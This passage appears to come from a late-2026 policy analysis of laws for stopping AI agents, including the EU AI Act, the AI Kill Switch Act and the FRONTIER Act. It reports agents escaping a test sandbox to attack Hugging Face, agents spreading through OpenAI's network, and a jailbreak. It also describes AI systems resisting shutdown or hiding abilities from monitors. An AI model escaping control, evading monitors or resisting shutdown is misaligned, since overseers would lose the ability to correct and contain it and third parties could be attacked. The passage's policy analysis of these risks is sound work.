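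He proposes that the law require a working way to stop an agent at each point where somebody controls part of it. Governments would also have emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on, such as cloud services, and regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence. Because some stops will fail, he also wants backups and plans for repairing the damage. Emergency power over cloud services would be useful if a developer couldn't find all the copies of its model, as happened to OpenAI in July. But a mistaken order could cut off many customers unconnected to the problem.

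Perez complains that the EU's AI Act doesn't settle who may order a suspension. That is a fair criticism of Article 14, which requires a stop button, but the Act is clearer about general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, it may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

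The Commission can fine a developer that ignores its request. The maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. This procedure would suit a dispute like the one over Fable, in which the two sides disagreed about the evidence, but it would be far too slow to stop agents already attacking someone. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it might not have covered the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

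### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would let the secretary of homeland security order an AI company to stop or restrict a system. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

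- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

Only the second requires anyone to have suffered harm, so the government could act on an early warning. But the last is very broad. An agent that deletes the wrong emails is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so officials would have to decide when such behavior was serious enough to act on. The bill requires their response to be proportionate.

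The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and tell users. It could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. These rules would give a company much more protection than Anthropic had in June. The secretary would also have to explain the decision to Congress.

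The bill doesn't say when a system may restart, and the order has no expiry date. By contrast, the Clean Air Act, as Perez describes it, lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order lasting up to 60 days when there isn't time to sue. A similar limit here would make the government justify a long shutdown.

A company that defied an order could face a fine of $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system. That is about $1.4 million a day, so the smallest of them would have to comply. A company that earned $20 billion a year would take in about $55 million a day and might prefer to pay the fine, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

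The sponsors cited both the Hugging Face attack and the controls on Fable and Mythos when they announced the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. But the bill might not have applied to either. It excludes anything that happens within "structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, but the bill should make that clear. The Fable jailbreak probably wouldn't count as a covered incident, because it exposed only a few known flaws.

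### After the November elections

The FRONTIER Act, the broader bill that might override state laws, comes closer to covering dangerous tests. As introduced, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That could include a training run or an internal evaluation. But it is hard to prove that a risk is imminent. When OpenAI's responders saw agents communicating and moving around its network in June, they would have struggled to show that a catastrophe was about to follow.

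Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, he will be better placed to promote it in the next session, because House Democrats have elected him to their leadership and their party won control of both chambers in November.

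Lau and colleagues describe growing interest in the subject, with more than two dozen House members joining a new cross-party group on AI safety and an association of business leaders calling for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Politico reported that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, was also adding disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. She might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

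Donald Trump could still veto any of these bills. In September he dismissed AI companies' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". His administration has already forced a company to withdraw two models, so he may object less to the government having that power than to rules on how to use it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats hold about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need roughly 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.
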